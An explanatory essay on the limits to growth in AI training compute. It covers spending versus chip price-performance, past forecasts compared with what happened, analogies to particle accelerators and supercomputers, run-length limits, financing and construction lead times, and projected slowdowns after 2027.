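If developers stopped spending more on each training run, training compute could grow only as fast as the computation that a dollar buys. With a yearly growth factor of g, a hundredfold increase takes:

Years = ln 100 ÷ ln g

If training compute grows 5× a year, a 100-fold increase takes about 2.9 years (ln 100 ÷ ln 5). If the amortised cost per run stays constant and price-performance improves 1.49× a year, the same increase takes about 11.5 years (ln 100 ÷ ln 1.49).

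| Yearly growth in spending per run | Yearly growth in price-performance | Yearly growth in compute | Years for a hundredfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.36× | 1.49× | 5× | 2.9 |
| 2× | 1.49× | 2.98× | 4.2 |
| 1.2× | 1.49× | 1.79× | 7.9 |
| None | 1.49× | 1.49× | 11.5 |
| None | 1.40× | 1.40× | 13.7 |

Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025. A run 100 times as large would arrive around May 2028 in the first row's scenario and in early 2037 in the fourth row's. The 2028 run would have an amortised cost of about $16 billion, compared with $500 million for Grok 4.

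Growth in a company's stock of chips would slow more gradually, because a constant budget still adds chips every year. Suppose the computing power a company buys has been growing 2.5× a year, and then its budget stops rising. If it keeps its old chips, its total computing power grows 1.9× in the first year, 1.7× in the second and 1.6× in the third, then growth falls gradually towards 1.49× a year. A developer could also postpone the slowdown in training compute by putting a larger share of its chips into one run.

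### Early forecasts of the end of the trend

Researchers have predicted the end of rapid compute growth since OpenAI first described it. Carey (2018), in a guest post for AI Impacts, began with the division between money and hardware. The largest experiments were growing tenfold every 0.97 years, while the cost of computation fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years. Carey concluded that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, from about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero. (He multiplied by 0.97 where he should have divided, so the correct range is about 1.05 to 1.3 years, and his forecasts are 7–9% too long.)

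Carey then considered the most that anyone might spend. The Manhattan Project took about 1% of US GDP at its peak, and NASA's spending during the Apollo programme took about 0.5%. The trend would reach 1% of GDP, or $200 billion, in five to six years. It would reach the research budgets of Amazon and Google, about $20 billion each, in 3.5 to 4.5 years. A thousandfold gain from specialised chips would add three or four years, so he estimated that the trend could last another 3.5 to 10 years.

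The tenfold rate ended much sooner than Carey's figures, which he had offered as upper bounds. The compute used in the largest runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021. Spending limits didn't cause the slowdown, since even Grok 4, seven years after his estimate, cost a fortieth of what he thought a company could afford. He was right that the growth depended mainly on spending and couldn't last at that speed.

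Garfinkel (2018), in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, questioned whether fast compute growth was good news for AI progress. Suppose AI ability doubles every year. If compute grows 1.4× a year, each doubling of compute brings about two doublings of ability. If compute actually grows tenfold a year, each doubling brings only 0.3 doublings of ability. The progress is the same, but it costs far more and depends on an input that can't keep growing so fast. Garfinkel compared this with drug development, where output has stayed steady despite exponentially rising research budgets, and expected AI progress to slow "pretty soon" unless something major changed.

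The first half of the argument still holds, since a fast-growing input implies a lower return on each unit. There is less evidence of the predicted slowdown. Growth in training compute did fall to four- or fivefold a year, but *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) cites a steady trend from 2019 to 2025 in which the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate doubled every seven months. Garfinkel had allowed that there might be good reasons for optimism, such as a threshold of compute beyond which systems become much more useful.

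The most detailed forecast came from Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They priced OpenAI's compute trend line at Google's cloud rates, about $450 per petaflop/s-day. On that trend, a model would cost $450 million to train by the end of 2021. The cost would pass that of the National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory ($3.5 billion), in October 2022 and US GDP in June 2026. Even if FLOP per dollar doubled every two years, it would pass US GDP by May 2027. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years, if it hadn't already.

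They also expected a shortage of chips. They estimated that a model on the trend line at the end of 2025 would need every accelerator in every data centre for three years. They thought they had probably overcounted the accelerators, but a tenfold error would move the date by only a year. The third limit they identified was traffic between chips, which they called arguably the main obstacle to larger models.

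Lohn and Musser were right about the break and partly right about supply, because chips did become scarce. They were wrong to expect that developers would rely more on better algorithms and specialised applications as compute growth slowed. Training compute rose about 1,600-fold between GPT-3 and Grok 4, and xAI built a cluster of 200,000 chips despite the difficulty of communication between them. Lohn and Musser also guessed that GPT-4 would need at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days and cost about $200 million, assuming it would be a hundred times the size of GPT-3. GPT-4 actually used roughly half that compute, at an amortised cost of about $40 million.

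### Particle accelerators

The record energy of particle accelerators grew exponentially on rising budgets, and then the money ran out. These machines push protons or other particles to high energies and smash them into a target or each other. M. Stanley Livingston, who helped Ernest Lawrence build the first cyclotron, a circular accelerator, plotted the record energy against time on a logarithmic scale, and physicists still call such a plot a Livingston chart. The first cyclotron reached 80,000 electronvolts in 1931, and Fermilab, near Chicago, reached 400 billion electronvolts (400 GeV) at the end of 1972. That is a five-million-fold rise, or 1.44× a year, which is a factor of ten about every six years.

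Better designs and bigger budgets both contributed to this growth. The construction costs below are rounded, and I converted them using US consumer prices. They don't all cover the same buildings and equipment.

| Machine | Beam energy | Approximate cost (1993 dollars) | Cost per GeV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bevatron, Berkeley, 1954 | 6.2 GeV | $54 million | $8.7 million |
| Main Ring, Fermilab, 1972 | 400 GeV | $860 million | $2.2 million |
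| Superconducting Super Collider, Texas, cancelled 1993 | 20,000 GeV | $11 billion | $0.55 million |

From the Bevatron to Fermilab, particle accelerator energy rose 65-fold, cost 16-fold and energy per dollar fourfold. On a log scale, bigger budgets account for two thirds of the growth. The split is almost the same for the planned step to the Super Collider. The cost per GeV fell at a continuous rate of 0.07 a year, which is also the median rate in Farmer and Lafond's data.

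Beam energy does not reflect the large technical gain from colliding two beams head-on, which makes far more of their energy available to create new particles than hitting a fixed target with one beam. In 1981 CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, turned a 400 GeV ring into a collider, which raised the useful energy of its collisions from about 27 GeV to 540 GeV without building a new ring.

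The Super Collider's ring would have been 87 kilometres around. Its estimated cost rose from $4.4 billion to more than $11 billion, and Congress cancelled it in October 1993. By then the government had spent about $2 billion and contractors had dug 23 kilometres of tunnel. The energy record hardly moved for the next 16 years, until CERN's Large Hadron Collider overtook Fermilab's Tevatron in 2009. Between 1972 and 2022, record beam energy grew 17-fold, or about 6% a year.

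Cheaper designs didn't help much in those years because using them meant buying a whole new machine. But AI developers replace their chips every few years anyway, so a constant budget would still buy them more computation with each new generation.

### The fastest supercomputers

Supercomputers give a better idea of growth on nearly constant budgets. The fastest machine on the first Top500 list, in June 1993, reached 59.7 billion FLOP/s. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, reached 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in June 2022, an 18-million-fold increase, or 1.78× a year. The 1.45× annual rate that Pilz and colleagues quote for 1994 to 2023 would give only about a 48,000-fold increase over 29 years, so it seems to describe the more recent part of the period.

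Growth was 1.94× a year up to China's Tianhe-2 in 2013, then slowed to 1.41× a year until El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, took the record in November 2024.

ASCI Red, the first machine on the list to pass a trillion FLOP/s, cost about $46 million in 1997, and Frontier cost about $600 million. After inflation, Frontier cost seven times as much and was a million times as fast. Bigger budgets account for only 14% of that growth in speed, and speed per dollar improved 1.6× a year. The split for AI training runs is almost the reverse, with spending accounting for most of the growth.

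The recent slowdown came mainly from the hardware. Pilz and colleagues put the cost of Summit, the record holder in 2018, at about $200 million in 2025 dollars. El Capitan cost about three times as much and was 14 times as fast, so speed per dollar improved only about 1.27× a year and spending's share rose to about 41%. Governments were paying more and still getting slower growth. (Both costs are approximate.)

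Companies with faster-growing budgets soon overtook government labs. In March 2025, the US government's El Capitan had 22% of the speed of xAI's Colossus, by Pilz and colleagues' measure.

### The limit on training time

Longer runs have provided between a fifth and a third of the growth in training compute, and developers will probably exhaust this source before the others. A developer that trains for too long ends up with a model built on outdated chips and algorithms. Suppose a developer wants the best model it can finish by a fixed date. If it starts later, it has less time but better technology. Let x be the length of the run in years and r the continuous rate at which hardware and algorithms together improve. The value of the run is then proportional to:

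x × exp(−r × x)

This is largest when x = 1 ÷ r. Epoch AI uses growth of 3× a year for algorithms and 1.35× for price-performance, so:

- r = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.099 + 0.300 = 1.399
- x = 1 ÷ 1.399 = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months

That matches Epoch AI's estimate of 8.6 months (interval 6.1 to 14.2 months). If training time keeps growing at its recent rate of 1.4× a year, the largest runs would reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029. Epoch AI's earlier *The Longest Training Run* used a model to conclude that runs should last less than three months if developers can't upgrade their hardware partway through. Epoch AI now thinks developers can add new chips during a run, with some engineering work.

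Without the 1.4× from longer runs, 5× growth would become 3.6×, and a hundredfold increase would take 3.6 years instead of 2.9. Developers could make up the difference with more chips. The amortised cost would be the same, but they would have to buy or rent more hardware at once, so the limit on run length makes the purchase bill grow faster. If algorithms improved 2× a year instead of 3×, that limit would move, and the best run length would be about 12 months.

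### Money and construction to 2030

Epoch AI's dashboard optimistically describes the main trends, including compute and cost, as seemingly "set to continue through 2030". Pilz and colleagues calculated that, if they did, the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. They thought chip production and funding could probably keep up, but that power would be the main constraint. A nine-month run on that machine would have an amortised hardware cost of nearly $50 billion.

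Total spending is already larger than early forecasters imagined. The Next Web (2026) reports that Wall Street's forecast for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July. The July figure is more than three times the sum Carey thought only the US government could put into one experiment, although companies spread the money over many data centres and uses.

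The largest cloud companies can't pay for much more growth in spending from their earnings. Their capital spending has been growing about 70% a year and their operating cash flow about 23%, according to Epoch AI estimates cited by The Next Web. Spending was on course to overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Amazon's cash flow after capital spending fell to $1.2 billion in the year to March, from about $26 billion a year earlier. By June, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had raised $255 billion in debt and new shares, more than twice the 2025 total, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026).

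Spending has grown 1.70× a year and price-performance 1.49×, which together account for the 2.5× annual growth in the computing power of new chips. If companies could increase spending only as fast as their cash flow, which is growing 1.23× a year, new computing power would grow 1.8× a year, and a hundredfold increase would take 7.6 years. Companies can postpone this slowdown by borrowing, as they did in 2026, for as long as lenders expect AI to pay off.

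The leading developers could still increase their compute faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five with the most resources used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If the top two started with 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, with compute per dollar growing 1.49× a year, 4× growth would require companies to spend 4 ÷ 1.49 = 2.7 times as much on AI every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would pass $7 trillion in 2029, about 6–7% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks growth on that scale is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up the economy.

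Construction time may slow compute growth before a lack of money does. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. Buying chips takes about six months, building a data centre takes one to two years, and building a new chip factory takes four to five. Investors also want to see returns before they pay for the next step. The trend at the time implied that OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

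The evidence since then is mixed. The essay forecast Meta's Hyperion data centre for late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now lists 3.7 million H100-equivalents (the computing power of that many H100 chips) there by January 2028. Gigawatt-scale sites take about two years to build, at the fast end of the essay's estimate. But the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and current plans fall short of that pace. Continuing the trend from Colossus 2's 1.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2026 would give 6 million by January 2028, well above Hyperion's planned size. Developers can also train across several sites, so the largest site doesn't strictly limit the size of a training run.

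### Forecasts of a slowdown

Several forecasters expect a slowdown between 2027 and 2030. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on a forum for AI researchers, argues that funding can't sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. It would then take until about 2050 to repeat this decade's increase in pretraining compute. This is roughly consistent with compute growing 1.49× a year, which would produce a 2,900-fold increase in 20 years. At 5× a year, the same increase takes about five years.

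Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written a series of essays on AI scaling, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, he explains that developers can still expand reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, by about ten times before it takes as much compute as pretraining. That expansion would less than double total training compute. If pretraining takes 1 unit and reinforcement learning rises from 0.1 to 1, the total rises from 1.1 to 2.

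Ord told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that halving a model's remaining error takes a million times as much compute. That increase would take 8.6 years if compute grew 5× a year, and about 35 years if it grew 1.49× a year.

*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* argues that progress would stay fast even if AI spending stopped growing as a share of GDP. Better algorithms give the equivalent of 3× more compute a year and better hardware gives 1.4×, for a combined 4.2×, or a tenfold gain every 1.6 years. This assumes algorithms would keep improving at the same pace if compute grew more slowly.

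Whitfill and colleagues assume the opposite. In their model, researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute. In the long run:

Growth rate of algorithms = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of experimental compute

λ measures how much extra experiments speed up research, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5× a year. If compute for experiments has grown 5× a year, λ ÷ β is ln 3.5 ÷ ln 5, or 0.78. If compute grew only 1.49× a year, algorithms would improve about 1.36× a year, and the combined gain would be about 2× a year. That is tenfold every 3.2 years, half the pace in the reply to Ord.

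OpenAI's own spending forecasts imply that its compute growth will slow around 2028. Under those forecasts, the model projects that AI agents able to complete month-long software tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

The model assumes that compute, not the number or skill of researchers, limits algorithmic progress. If AI systems take over much of the research, algorithms could keep improving quickly on a constant compute budget. Whitfill and colleagues' main test, on two families of AI models of different sizes, supports the link between training compute and task length but doesn't test whether experiments lead to better algorithms.
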